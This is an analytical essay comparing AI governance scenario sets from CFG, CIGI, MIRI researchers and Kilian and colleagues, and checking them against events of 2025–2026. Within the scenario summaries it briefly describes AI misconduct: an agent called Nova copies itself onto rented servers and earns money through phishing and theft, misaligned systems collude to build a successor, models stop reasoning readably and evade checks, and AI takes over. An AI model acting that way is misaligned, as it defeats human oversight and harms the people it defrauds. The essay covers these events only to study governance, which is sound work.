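Two scenario sets, from Brussels and Ottawa, are for governments that mostly have to react to the AI race, whereas RAND and *Foreign Affairs* wrote for a government that can change its course. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) published ten linked stories in July 2025, arranged by how fast AI improves and how many developers share the lead. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a workshop that spring with the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. CIGI's scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, whether people can control it, and how many actors have it. In both sets, laws, treaties and wars are mostly responses to the technology.

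### Nine parameters, two axes

CFG's initial design was more political than the one it published. Its team started with 25 factors and kept the nine that mattered most to policymakers and depended least on one another. Each of the nine either happens or does not, which allows 512 combinations.

Two of the nine concern relations between governments. One is a rivalry in which the US and China have both launched huge projects to win an AI race. The other is a binding agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, to restrict development of the most powerful models. Because the two are separate, rivals can also have a treaty, a combination that a cooperation–conflict axis leaves out.

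Domestic regulation has no parameter of its own. Nationalising AI companies counts as a sign of rivalry, so that kind of state control cannot vary independently of it. Coordination requires a broader agreement than one between only the US and China, which counts the same as no deal.

The team used morphological analysis to narrow down the combinations, as the UK government did, but also dropped those of little use to policymakers. It ruled out combinations that had an arms race but no AI able to greatly speed up AI research, because governments would probably not make AI a national security priority without such AI. This removed 128 combinations. The four exclusions that CFG describes leave 210, which the team grouped into about ten stories, dropping variations that would not change a policymaker's decisions.

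CFG's own Arms Race scenario casts doubt on the first exclusion. In 2026 the American president starts a secret project after an AI system finds unknown security flaws in widely used software. AI does not write most of the project's code until about a year later. Hacking skill is enough to start the race, so a race could also happen in a world where AI never learns to do research.

Twenty experts from academia, civil society and government commented on the drafts, and CFG excluded anyone directly affiliated with industry. In the first Arms Race draft, state-backed competition ended in open conflict. Some of the experts thought the powers might instead settle into a long, tense standoff, so CFG wrote both endings.

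CFG's scenarios share contributors with several other sets, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. CFG's advisers included two people who helped write *AI 2027*, a RAND researcher and the two people who wrote CIGI's workshop report. Two people who helped write the OECD's capability scenarios also contributed. In one CFG ending, for example, misaligned AI systems agree to build a common successor, much as they do in *AI 2027*.

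### The five scenarios

The published set has two axes, speed and concentration, which *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) describes as "not precisely defined". The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* defines centralised development as having a single dominant actor, but Big AI, the scenario about corporate concentration, has five leading companies. The scenarios' positions on the axes are therefore only relative. In the table, speed is the factor by which computing power for the largest training run initially grows each year, and concentration is based on the scenario narratives.

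| Scenario | Speed | Who leads development | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5 | Many developers, with open models close behind | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | 3 | Five American companies | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | 3.25 | Three American companies, with Chinese competitors | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | 3.25 | One state-backed project each in the US and China | Hot War; Multipolar World |
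| Take-off | 3.5 | One American and one Chinese company | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

CFG uses technology to tell its scenarios apart, but two of them show that nearly the same technology can produce opposite politics. Diplomacy and Arms Race start with the same growth in computing power, and CFG's projections for how far AI automates research are the same in both until 2027. Yet Diplomacy leads to safety summits and Arms Race to secret military projects.

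### What governments do in the ten endings

| Ending | Domestic regulation | International coordination | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Bright Winter | Hardly described | Voluntary work on biosecurity | Trade war, but the AI race has faded |
| Decentralised Mayhem | Bans on releasing large open-weight models | The US, EU and China harmonise the bans | Cyberattacks strain relations |
| The Agent Economy | US restricts open models; EU requires publicly funded ones to be open | None described | US–China race fades; US and EU disagree |
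| Silicon Blackmail | US restricts open models; EU steps up enforcement | None described | US–China race fades; US–EU standoff |
| Licensed Utopia | Licences, audits and a 25% AI tax | Treaty among the US, EU, China and dozens more | Preparations for cyberwar |
| Unstable Pause | Ban on releasing more capable models, later loosened for state projects | US–China deal | Hidden military competition |
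| Hot War | Secret state-backed projects | US refuses a pause | War over Taiwan |
| Multipolar World | Sweeping limits on commercial AI | Truce with outside auditors | Three wary blocs and repeated cyberattacks |
| The Cognitive Revolution | Few limits on AI, strict biosecurity | AI systems help create something close to a world government | US and China back competing companies |
| Loss of Control | Few limits on AI, strict biosecurity | AI systems bargain among themselves | US and China back competing companies, then AI takes over |

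The two Arms Race endings are the clearest case of one technological path leading to different political results. They share a history up to July 2028, when China proposes a pause in military AI and the US refuses because nobody could verify it. They diverge a month later, when the Chinese president decides to invade Taiwan in one ending and blockade it in the other. The invasion leads to a war in which each side bombs the other's data centres. The blockade leads to a nuclear standoff and then a truce, with auditors stationed at data centres and chip factories. As ordinary use of AI becomes hard to tell apart from secret training, governments severely restrict commercial systems.

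In Big AI, law accounts for much of the difference between The Agent Economy and Silicon Blackmail. In The Agent Economy, the US effectively bans the open release of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but a European company builds a competitive model on European computers. One American company leaves the EU and four stay. In Silicon Blackmail, the US bars cloud providers from hosting training runs for open models above that threshold, claims authority over providers abroad, and threatens tighter chip controls. Europe has few alternatives to American AI when the American companies threaten to leave.

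CFG has published two versions of what happens next. In the version on CFG's website, the European Commission refuses to yield and American companies begin pausing their EU operations. In the paper by Özcan and colleagues, the EU gives in and weakens its rules. The companies have similar leverage in both, so the technology does not determine whether the regulation survives.

In Diplomacy, the technology matters more. An AI agent called Nova copies itself onto rented servers and makes about $140,000, mainly from phishing and stolen cryptocurrency. The incident frightens the public and leads to a 2028 summit where countries agree to pool money for safety research. In 2029 the American and Chinese presidents agree to stop their companies from releasing more capable models, though both countries keep developing them internally.

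The endings differ in whether safety research succeeds. In Licensed Utopia, researchers learn to detect deception in AI systems, and a treaty follows. The treaty lets companies develop models up to a capability limit, which member countries review every year and can raise by a supermajority. The IAEA audits the companies. In Unstable Pause, new models stop reasoning in readable text and become harder to check. In 2031 the US lets its leading company use restricted AI agents for government science, and China does the same within days.

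The agreement in Unstable Pause also affects the technology. Its release ban keeps foreign safety institutes from studying the most capable models, which slows their research. But Licensed Utopia begins under the same ban, and there the research succeeds, so readers cannot tell how much harm the ban did. A third ending with the same technical difficulties, but with access for outside scientists, would have made the ban's effect clearer.

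On a generous reading, the ten endings cover about six of the eight possible combinations of the three governance factors, many more than the 2023 UK scenarios do. Multipolar World has strict limits, an agreement and intense rivalry, while The Agent Economy has conflicting rules and a fading US–China race. The two missing combinations both pair light regulation with strong coordination. Diplomacy comes close to this pairing for a few months after the 2028 summit, when governments share safety research and companies keep developing AI without major new legal limits.

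### How far governance follows technology

In its background analysis, the Centre for Future Generations expects mostly national or regional rules if AI progress is slow. In that case, it does not expect governments to take over AI companies, or the US and China to collaborate closely unless accidents push them to. If progress is fast, governments could regulate strictly, form military partnerships with companies, or fail to act in time.

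On this view, the pace of AI affects how urgently governments feel they must act, but does not determine what they do. This view is more useful to someone drafting a law for very capable AI than the World Economic Forum's jobs scenarios, in which regulation is weak whenever AI advances quickly.

Politics sometimes affects technology as well. In CFG's projections, regulatory uncertainty slows the growth of AI models in Big AI from about 2027, and the invasion of Taiwan slows the growth of computing power in Hot War. CFG chose these figures to fit the narratives, so they are not independent estimates.

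The set is less helpful for judging existing rules. In *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis*, the Centre for Future Generations warns that the EU's AI Act, which took more than three years to pass, covers only some of the issues and could lock institutions into a framework that does not fit how AI develops. The warning may be right, but testing it would require two scenarios with the same starting technology and different versions of the Act. European enforcement differs between the Big AI endings, but so do American policy and Europe's ability to build its own AI.

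CFG defends its method as a practical way to support decisions and does not claim that others could apply it everywhere. It gives no probabilities because it wants policymakers to consider each future and the choices that could lead there. It also admits that grouping the combinations removed some finer variations. This defence is fair for a set meant to start discussions, and the stories contain plenty of decisions to discuss. The defence is less convincing for an official who wants to know which decision caused an outcome.

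### The Ottawa workshop

About 30 people attended the CIGI workshop on 26 March 2025, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, explains that the organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of controllability and three arrangements of leading developers (many, two or one), giving 30 combinations. The organisers chose five scenarios for 2030, favouring extreme futures because governments tend to neglect them.

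In AI Stall, AI systems are hardly better than those of 2026, and in Precarious Precipice they are just short of matching people at everything. The other three scenarios have superintelligence. In Hypercompetition several companies or two states control their own systems, in Hyperpower one actor controls the only system, and in Rogue ASI nobody can control it. The table lists some measures that participants proposed.

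| Scenario | National measures | International cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Better coordination between departments, studies of job losses | Allies share safety information and testing methods |
| Precarious Precipice | Licences for developing and using AI, laws that can adapt quickly | Joint work across jurisdictions, with verification |
| Hypercompetition | Competition law, advance agreements on nationalisation, careful export controls | Rivals share information and verify compliance |
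| Hyperpower | Emergency plans, archives that do not depend on computers | New institutions, agreements made before superintelligence exists |
| Rogue ASI | Kill switches, isolated networks, stockpiles | Verified agreements to prevent it |

Participants wanted international cooperation in every scenario, mainly to share information when AI was weaker, and to prevent war, tyranny or extinction when there was superintelligence. The scenarios did not use political and geopolitical conditions as variables, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota list them among the other factors that readers could vary themselves.

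Governance still helps determine one of the three variables, the number of leading developers. Governments can reduce it by merging companies or restricting chips, and increase it through competition law or by permitting open models. As with centralisation in the RAND scenarios, readers cannot tell from the number of developers which policy, if any, produced it.

In one comparison, the workshop varied the politics while holding the technology fixed. Different groups discussed an American and a Chinese monopoly on controllable superintelligence. Some participants called the Chinese case "the worst thing that could possibly happen", while several regarded the US as an ally whose values would reduce the danger. When asked what would happen if that alliance weakened, some suggested hoping to stay on America's good side.

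This comparison may be more useful to a country in Canada's position than adding another level of AI capability, because the country's security would depend on its relations with whoever had the system. CIGI also lists a version in which several governments share control of the only superintelligence, but its workshop summary does not discuss that case. Comparing it with the two national monopolies would have tested what shared control could achieve.

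### Acting before the scenario begins

Treating technology as a given suits Canada reasonably well. Canada cannot control how fast the leading American and Chinese developers move, but it can protect its networks, support workers who lose their jobs, and prepare agreements for larger powers to join later. Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments outside the leading AI powers prepare such agreements if those powers will not yet cooperate.

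The approach works less well for the most dangerous scenarios, where the best response has to come before the scenario begins. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it would most likely be too late to stop a rogue superintelligence once it existed, so their main advice is to prevent anyone from building one. If governments succeeded, the scenario would not happen, so the workshop could identify what governments should have done but had no scenario for examining how they would do it.

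The same problem affects the report's distinction between "no regrets" policies and "necessary bets", which suit particular futures. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that governments may need to pursue both kinds as soon as possible because AI could advance suddenly. But the bet for AI Stall includes removing regulatory obstacles to rapid adoption, while the bets for Precarious Precipice include international limits on adoption if too many decisions pass from people to machines. A government could encourage adoption while preparing the legal power to limit it, but it could not fully pursue both bets at once.

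The report describes itself as a starting point and says it uses three variables for simplicity. It deliberately does not limit its proposals to what is politically feasible today, because crises such as the pandemic quickly changed what governments were willing to do. These are good reasons to discuss drastic measures early, but they do not explain why governments appear mainly as users of the advice and seldom as a cause of the scenarios.

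Two footnotes contain the idea for a scenario that would fill this gap, in which AI stops short of human level because governments jointly ban anything more capable, rather than because researchers run into technical obstacles. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think such a world could be highly prosperous and much less precarious than one where technical obstacles set the limit, though difficult to maintain. A full version of the scenario would have to specify who inspects the data centres, what happens when a country leaves the agreement, and how much research can continue. Officials could then compare it with Precarious Precipice, which has much the same technology without the ban.

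## Research scenarios that make governance the main variable

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) sets out four scenarios, each a different way of governing AI. One is a joint ban on more capable AI, an idea that CIGI's workshop report mentions only in two footnotes. Barnett and Scher are on a governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. They assume throughout that AI will far surpass people and will be very hard to control, so their scenarios differ mainly in governance while the technology stays much the same.

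*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) begins with 14 factors that can combine in more than 15 million ways. The three researchers, from the National Intelligence University in the United States, published the study in the journal *Futures* in August 2023.

### Four ways of governing AI

In Barnett and Scher's Off Switch and Halt scenario, governments first build an Off Switch, the means to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. They track chips, prepare legal powers and decide who can give the order. The Halt is a worldwide moratorium on the most capable AI, perhaps for decades, while safer uses in fields such as medicine continue. It could begin as an American pause if the United States were far enough ahead to negotiate before others caught up.

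In the US National Project scenario, the US government takes increasing control of American developers and tries to keep advanced AI from everyone else. It uses AI to automate AI research, aiming for superintelligence and a lead that no other country can challenge. Barnett and Scher list seven ways this could fail, including a Chinese lead, war, misaligned AI and an authoritarian seizure of power in the US.

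Light-Touch resembles the world of early 2025. Company executives decide what to build, although the government may require better protection against theft. In Threat of Sabotage, the US and China hold back each other's AI by threatening cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Each must be able to see what the other is building and wreck it in time. Laboratories therefore need security good enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for a rival government to get in.

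| Regime | Domestic control | International coordination | Rivalry | Risks rated highest | Barnett and Scher's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Strict limits on dangerous AI | Worldwide moratorium with monitoring | Held in check by verification | Bad lock-in (medium) | Favoured, though hard to achieve and incomplete |
| US National Project | State direction or ownership | Little, though allies might join | Intense | Loss of control, war, bad lock-in (all high) | Extremely dangerous |
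| Light-Touch | Weak, apart from security | None at first | Described in two ways | Loss of control, misuse (both high) | Extremely unsafe and unlikely to last |
| Threat of Sabotage | Left open | Little needed, though agreements could help | Intense | War (high) | Dangerous, with doubtful stability |

"Lock-in" means that harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher worry most about loss of control, which they consider the default result of building superintelligence soon. They conclude that only the Halt avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) repeats this conclusion. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues develop the Halt into a proposed treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

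An appendix to the 2025 paper lists the assumptions behind the verdict, including that alignment is hard, that defences will often fail against AI-enabled weapons, and that a Halt is politically and technically feasible. Someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would need to lower the ratings for loss of control, which would benefit the National Project and Light-Touch most.

The ratings also seem to apply to a Halt that has already been achieved, since the difficulty of achieving one is listed separately, among the drawbacks. The table has no row for a Halt that governments agree to and then break.

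### What the regimes tie together

Each regime is rated as a fixed combination of features. Between Light-Touch and the National Project, the misuse rating falls from high to low, while the ratings for war and lock-in rise from medium to high. But the two regimes differ both in who runs the laboratories and in what the laboratories are for. A government could take over laboratories to guard them without seeking dominance over other countries, and that might reduce misuse without adding much to the risk of war. Barnett and Scher discuss softer forms of state involvement but don't rate them.

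Some of the links have reasons behind them. Domestic control can affect rivalry, for example, because a state-run race for superintelligence would alarm Beijing more than ordinary commercial development would. The link is less clear under Light-Touch. In one passage, Barnett and Scher expect foreign governments to steal American models and intense competition to follow. In another, they suggest that China would feel no need to race because the United States would not appear to be racing.

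One missing bundle is strict regulation of private companies by a government that has no treaty and isn't trying to dominate the world. The paper includes the measures for this as options within Light-Touch, such as compulsory safety standards, inspections, limits on how many firms may operate and central allocation of computing power. But a country that adopted all of them would hardly be regulating lightly. The paper rates private development only under loose regulation, so a legislator cannot see how far a strong regulator might reduce the high risk of misuse.

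Barnett and Scher argue that a pause in one country cannot last long while other countries advance, and they would probably say the same about domestic rules in general. That is a good argument against relying on national law forever. But they also think a domestic pause could provide more time and show other governments that the United States is serious, so it deserves a scenario, even a short one.

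The set also has no separate scenario for a verified agreement between rivals under which AI development continues. Barnett and Scher include it only as one possible ending of Light-Touch, citing an earlier proposal called Chips for Peace. The US and China watch each other's projects and slowly build more capable systems, much as they do in Plan A of *AI 2040*. Barnett and Scher object that nobody can yet tell reliably whether an advanced system is aligned, so a treaty could not ban misaligned AI and still allow rapid progress. This objection is serious, but it justifies giving the regime a high risk rating rather than leaving it unrated.

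That second bundle is close to an Off Switch that nobody has used. Barnett and Scher mainly ask governments to build the Off Switch, and they stress that building it does not commit anyone to a Halt. But they rate the Off Switch and the Halt together, so a government that is willing to prepare for a moratorium but undecided about starting one can't tell from the ratings what preparation alone would achieve.

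### Six factors about governance

Kilian and colleagues sorted 14 factors, which they call dimensions, into three groups: technological change, the social setting and control. Their appendix defines the possible values of each dimension. Six dimensions concern governance, institutions, developers or racing. The numbers in the table are average survey scores from 0 to 1, with impact first and likelihood second. Higher impact scores generally mean more harm to society and security.

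| Dimension | Possible values, with impact and likelihood |
|---|---|
| Race dynamics | Cooperation (0.13, 0.37); isolation (0.60, 0.49); monopolisation by companies (0.71, 0.63); arms race (0.86, 0.67) |
| International governance | Weak (0.73, 0.44); moderate, with shared norms (0.34, 0.49); strong, with agreements and inspections (0.15, 0.43) |
| Safety governance among companies | Decreasing (0.79, 0.39); moderate (0.29, 0.54); strengthened, with common outside standards (0.12, 0.49) |
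| Who develops advanced AI first | Coalition of states (0.15, 0.38); one country (0.39, 0.60); company or other institution (0.77, 0.70); individual (0.56, 0.31) |
| Where it is developed | US, Western Europe and close allies (0.20, 0.78); Asia-Pacific, including Russia and the Middle East (0.66, 0.54); Africa or Latin America (0.53, 0.27) |
| Diffusion | Decentralised (0.40, 0.49); several leading companies in several countries (0.56, 0.66); one laboratory or programme (0.75, 0.38) |

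The remaining eight cover AI's capability, the speed of the transition, the timeline, what accelerates progress, the type of AI, the dominant kind of risk, the main technical safety problem, and the safety techniques needed.

International governance and race dynamics are separate variables, so a scenario can combine an arms race with strong inspections. About 1.26 million of the 15,116,544 combinations include both. The two variables still overlap, because the definition of weak governance lists race dynamics as a possible cause, and "cooperation" is one of the values of race dynamics.

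The table has no dimension for domestic regulation. Safety governance covers what companies agree among themselves, so a licensing law would not fit there. State control is part of the definition of an arms race, in which governments restrict research and use leading companies as an arm of military power. The table therefore has no way to represent a country that controls its AI companies for safety reasons, with no arms race under way.

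### What the experts rated

The team received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. It approached universities, AI companies with safety teams, machine-learning researchers, and analysts in defence and intelligence, and also recruited through conferences and online forums. One open invitation, *AI Alternative Futures*, appeared on the forum LessWrong in April 2022.

Respondents rated their own expertise, from basic to expert. Those with basic knowledge gave widely scattered scores, while the others stayed closer to the average. In the discussion under *AI Alternative Futures*, the organiser called the survey "rather ambiguous". A second invitation, *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, announced fuller definitions and some new wording, so early and late respondents may have answered slightly different questions.

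Respondents rated each value on its own, so the likelihood scores are not probabilities (the four for race dynamics add up to 2.16). The scores are more useful for comparing values within a dimension. Respondents rated an arms race far more likely than cooperation, and its impact score was the second highest in the survey, after a very fast jump to superintelligence. But they rated weak and strong international governance almost equally likely.

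Those two results are hard to fit onto a single cooperation–conflict scale. If respondents had thought of strong governance as just the absence of racing, they should have rated it much less likely than weak governance. The survey gives some reason to treat governance and racing as separate factors, but it can't show whether respondents pictured rivals keeping a treaty, since nobody rated combinations.

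### From 15 million combinations to four stories

Kilian and colleagues also used morphological analysis, but after the consistency check they kept 1,120 pairs of values instead of complete combinations. For each pair, they averaged the two impact scores and the two likelihood scores. They then grouped the pairs with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of groups with similar values, and wrote four scenarios from the results.

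Each of the 1,120 pairs settles only two of the 14 dimensions, so the drop from 15 million combinations doesn't indicate a severe selection. The appendix lists 46 values for the dimensions (the text says 47), plus three superintelligence scenarios. Together these allow 1,119 pairs whose values come from different lists. Because this is so close to the published 1,120, the check probably removed very little apart from pairs within the same list.

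Averaging also hides how conditions affect each other. An arms race with weak governance has an impact score of about 0.80. An arms race with strong governance scores about 0.51, halfway between a very harmful condition and a fairly harmless one. Inspections might prevent most of the harm from a race, or the race might make the inspections worthless, but the average would be 0.51 either way. K-means would then place the pair near others with middling scores, whether or not they belonged in the same scenario.

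A separate network analysis split the values into two communities. One contained the arms race, weak governance, declining safety cooperation and a fast transition. The other contained cooperation, moderate and strong governance, and development by a coalition of states. This split is again nearly a cooperation–conflict axis. The regions also divided, with Asia-Pacific in the first community and the US and Western Europe in the second.

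The four finished scenarios are more varied than the two communities.

| Scenario | Race dynamics | Governance in the story | Who leads | Advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing Act | Isolation, with sporadic conflict | Little described | Individuals or a small group, in the US or EU | After about 2062 |
| Accelerating Change | Competing blocs and powerful monopolies | Fairly good, despite the rivalry | Western technology companies | About 2042 to 2062 |
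| Shadow Intelligent Networks | Monopolisation | Little described | Western developers of networked AI | About 2042 to 2062 |
| Emergence | Arms race | Secrecy, with some companies nationalised | Companies or state programmes in Asia | Before 2042 |

The variables remain most distinct in Accelerating Change, where safety standards and governance are fairly good although blocs of countries compete for dominance. Kilian and colleagues point out that similar scenarios seldom include such combinations. The method deserves credit for this combination, because an author who started from a single scale of good to bad relations would probably have missed it.

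The other scenarios again change several variables at once. The arms race appears only in Emergence, together with a very fast transition, centralised development and Asian leadership, so a reader cannot tell how much of the danger comes from the race and how much from the technology. The set also doesn't show what an arms race led by the United States would look like, which is roughly Barnett and Scher's National Project. No scenario is about cooperation between states or development by a coalition, although both were among the least harmful values in the survey. Even in Balancing Act, the mildest scenario, countries turn inward and cooperate less.

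### Regimes or parts

Barnett and Scher's regimes are easier to remember and argue about than Kilian's scenarios. A minister can recognise a proposal for a national project, and the paper lists about 400 research questions on the regimes and on the study of AI more generally. It also describes how one regime might turn into another. For example, a government running a national project might discover that its strategy was too dangerous and turn to a Halt, which would be simpler to carry out at home because the project had already merged the American developers. Kilian's scenarios are snapshots of conditions and give much less detail about how a government could get from one to another.

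The Kilian study is more useful for its table of dimensions than for its four scenarios. Officials who want to test an inspection treaty could take the Emergence scenario, change international governance to strong, and leave the other 13 dimensions alone. Race dynamics and international governance have only 12 combinations between them, few enough for a team to discuss even if it writes up only a few. Barnett and Scher's readers would have to separate a regime into its parts before they could do the same.

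Any set that starts with many variables has to select a few stories at the end, as the UK government did with its 32 combinations. Variables that were separate in the design can then merge again because the chosen stories always give them matching values. A small number of stories makes this more likely but does not force it. These four would keep domestic regulation, coordination and rivalry from merging in pairs:

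| Domestic regulation | International coordination | Great-power rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Weak | Low |
| Light | Strong | High |
| Strict | Weak | High |
| Strict | Strong | Low |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations. For example, strong coordination occurs once with intense rivalry and once without, and so does strict regulation. But any two factors determine the third, so no scenario combines strict regulation and strong coordination with intense rivalry. An author who cares most about that case should add it as a fifth scenario.

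## The sets compared, and tested against events of 2025 and 2026

No published set has separate axes for domestic regulation, international coordination and great-power rivalry, but three designs come close. The World Economic Forum's June 2025 set separates regulation from rivalry. Kilian and colleagues separate coordination from rivalry but have no dimension for national law. The nine-parameter design behind CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* had one parameter for a US–China race and another for a broad treaty, but the finished set varies technology instead.

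The table applies the five labels to 18 sets. It omits the sets from Deloitte and Nextcontinent, whose axes concern the results of using AI and the control of AI systems and computers.

| Set | Domestic regulation | International coordination | Great-power rivalry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2023 | Held fixed for the UK, outcome elsewhere | Merged with rivalry | Merged with coordination | One geopolitical axis and no new British policy |
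| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Held fixed for the UK, outcome elsewhere | Merged with rivalry | Merged with coordination | Shared standards and conflict count towards one score |
| *AI 2027* | Separate at the fork | Held fixed at the fork, then an outcome | Held fixed at the fork, then an outcome | The endings split on one American oversight vote |
| *AI 2040* | Merged, except between Plans C and C+ | Merged | Merged | Each plan is a package of policies |
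| OECD, 2024 | Merged with coordination | Merged with regulation | Outcome | The axes describe what governance achieves |
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD, 2026) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Only AI capability varies |
| World Economic Forum, June 2025 | Separate | Loosely merged with rivalry | Separate from regulation | The axes are regulatory stringency and volatility |
| World Economic Forum, December 2025 | Outcome | Merged with rivalry | Merged with coordination | "Stable" means both shared rules and little conflict |
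| World Economic Forum, January 2026 | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome | The axes are AI progress and workforce readiness |
| PwC | Merged | Merged | Merged | Nearly everything improves or deteriorates together |
| EY | Outcome | Absent | Absent | Strict rules are a response to AI failures |
| RAND, 2023 | Merged | Merged | Merged | One list of who controls AI |
| RAND, 2025 | Outcome | Outcome | Merged with the number of developers | The axes are centralisation and who gains |
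| Sullivan and Feldman | Outcome, as advice | Outcome, as advice | Separate for China's race | American policy is a response to each world |
| CFG | Outcome | Outcome | Outcome | The axes are speed and concentration |
| CIGI | Outcome, as advice | Outcome, as advice | Outcome, in part | The variables are capability, control and number of developers |
| Barnett and Scher | Merged | Merged | Merged | Each regime is a fixed bundle |
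| Kilian and colleagues | Absent | Separate | Separate | None of the 14 dimensions covers national law |

Eight of the 18 sets merge coordination with rivalry, at least loosely, and only Kilian's gives coordination its own variable. Regulation is an outcome in seven sets and part of a larger bundle in five.

### Where the stories fall

The labels describe how authors generated their stories. A set with no governance axis can still contain an informative story about a treaty, so we should check which of the eight futures the stories reach. The 18 sets contain 88 stories, counting each CFG ending and each *AI 2040* plan separately.

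Placing them requires a few rules. State control of developers counts as strict regulation. Coordination counts as strong only if an AI agreement includes both leading rivals or, in a calm world, most countries. If AI systems eventually take over negotiating or governing, the placement describes the period before they do. A placement is uncertain if the text leaves one factor open to judgement.

| Regulation | Coordination | Rivalry | Fairly clear | Uncertain | Total |
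|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strong | Low | None | Trust-Based Transformation, Decentralised Mayhem | 2 |
| Strict | Strong | High | Plan A, Multipolar World, Unstable Pause | Augmented Growth, The Corked Bottle, Licensed Utopia, Off Switch and Halt | 7 |
| Strict | Weak | Low | None | Negotiated Order, The Agent Economy, Silicon Blackmail | 3 |
| Strict | Weak | High | *AI 2027* slowdown ending, Plan B, Plan C+, Fortress Economics, Hot War, US National Project | Take-Off (UK), The New '90s, Emergence | 9 |
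| Light | Strong | Low | None | None | 0 |
| Light | Strong | High | None | None | 0 |
| Light | Weak | Low | None | AI Disappoints, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge, Transformation Economy, Fluid Order, A Bright Winter | 5 |
| Light | Weak | High | Unpredictable Advanced AI, AI "Wild West", *AI 2027* race ending, Plan C, Plan D, Survival of the Fastest, Loss of Control | AI Disrupts the Workforce, Slow Burn, Open Frontier, The Age of Displacement, Turbulent Times, Cold War 2, The Wild Frontier, The AGI Coup, The Cognitive Revolution, Light-Touch | 17 |

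Only 43 of the 88 stories fit into the table, and 27 of those placements are uncertain. The other 45 lack a value for at least one factor. The OECD's capability scenarios, for example, have none, while Sullivan and Feldman give advice on governance for their eight worlds but do not describe what governments do in them.

Rivalry is intense in 33 of the 43 stories, and 26 of those also have weak coordination. All 16 clear placements have intense rivalry. These counts reflect what authors like to write about, not what is likely. Several of the sets also share contributors, so the rows with the most stories contain fewer independent judgements than their totals suggest.

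Twelve stories combine strong national rules with no international agreement, nine of them under intense rivalry and three in calmer worlds. In seven of the nine, strict regulation means that a government directs, merges or nationalises AI developers, usually to beat a rival. Fortress Economics, another of the nine, is about business in general. Plan C+ is the only one of the 43 stories that is mainly about an ordinary law binding private AI companies while their government competes with a rival and has no treaty.

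Agreements between active rivals appear in seven stories, always alongside strict domestic rules. No author has written a full story in which rivals agree on something while leaving their own companies mostly alone. Two stories might qualify if they described national law more fully. Digitalized Order, from the World Economic Forum, has an American–Chinese bargain between continuing rivals, and Kilian's Accelerating Change has fairly good governance among competing blocs. The rivals in CFG's Diplomacy are also in this situation for a few months before its endings.

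The combination of calm relations and light regulation is rarer than the five placements suggest, because all five are uncertain. Two of the British stories, AI Disappoints and Knife's Edge, count as calm mostly because they describe no hostility. Only Fluid Order has calm relations and light rules as starting conditions, and it covers business regulation in general. This gap is unfortunate because it leaves few ways to study the effects of weak AI law separately from those of a foreign threat.

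### One European law that moved both ways

The European Union amended its AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. The amendment took effect on 27 July and postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment also banned "nudification" apps, which use AI to make fake nude images of people, and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban started to apply on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

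This amendment is hard to place on an axis from regulatory easing to tightening because it did both. It gave companies selling high-risk systems more time and closed the European market to makers of nudification apps. Averaging the two would suggest that little had changed. The World Economic Forum's June 2025 set has such an axis, and it is one of only two sets that treat regulation as a separate variable, so even a separate axis can miss changes like these. AI scenario sets would do better to name the rule that varies, such as a licence for developers or a ban on particular uses.

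The delay somewhat supports the Forum's January 2026 stories, in which regulation lags when AI advances quickly. The ban is a small counterexample, since it prohibits a narrow use that few people defend.

Both postponed deadlines also fall before 2030, when most of these sets take place, so the high-risk duties will apply by then unless the EU changes the law again. British authors could therefore include the duties as a foreign condition without breaking their own rule against new British policy. They could also write a scenario in which the EU delays the duties again, and compare the two.

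### Allies who refused and rivals who talked

The Paris declaration of February 2025 fits poorly on a cooperation–conflict axis. China signed it, while the United States and the United Kingdom, both allies of the host, France, declined. Someone told only that cooperation in Paris had been poor would probably guess that China had refused. The declaration is weak evidence about treaties, since signing a general statement is easier than accepting inspections, but it shows that friendly relations with the host were not enough to secure even a signature.

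Contacts between Washington and Beijing then increased during 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that the two governments had held their first AI dialogue by 24 September. During Xi's state visit that week, they agreed to set up the incident channel and, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), to hold another round in November. The American statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese statement calls them an AI dialogue.

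The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the White House and Trump resisted curbs. The American government was therefore discussing AI risks with its main rival while opposing stricter rules at home. This is close to the empty row with light regulation, strong coordination and intense rivalry, although the coordination is not yet strong.

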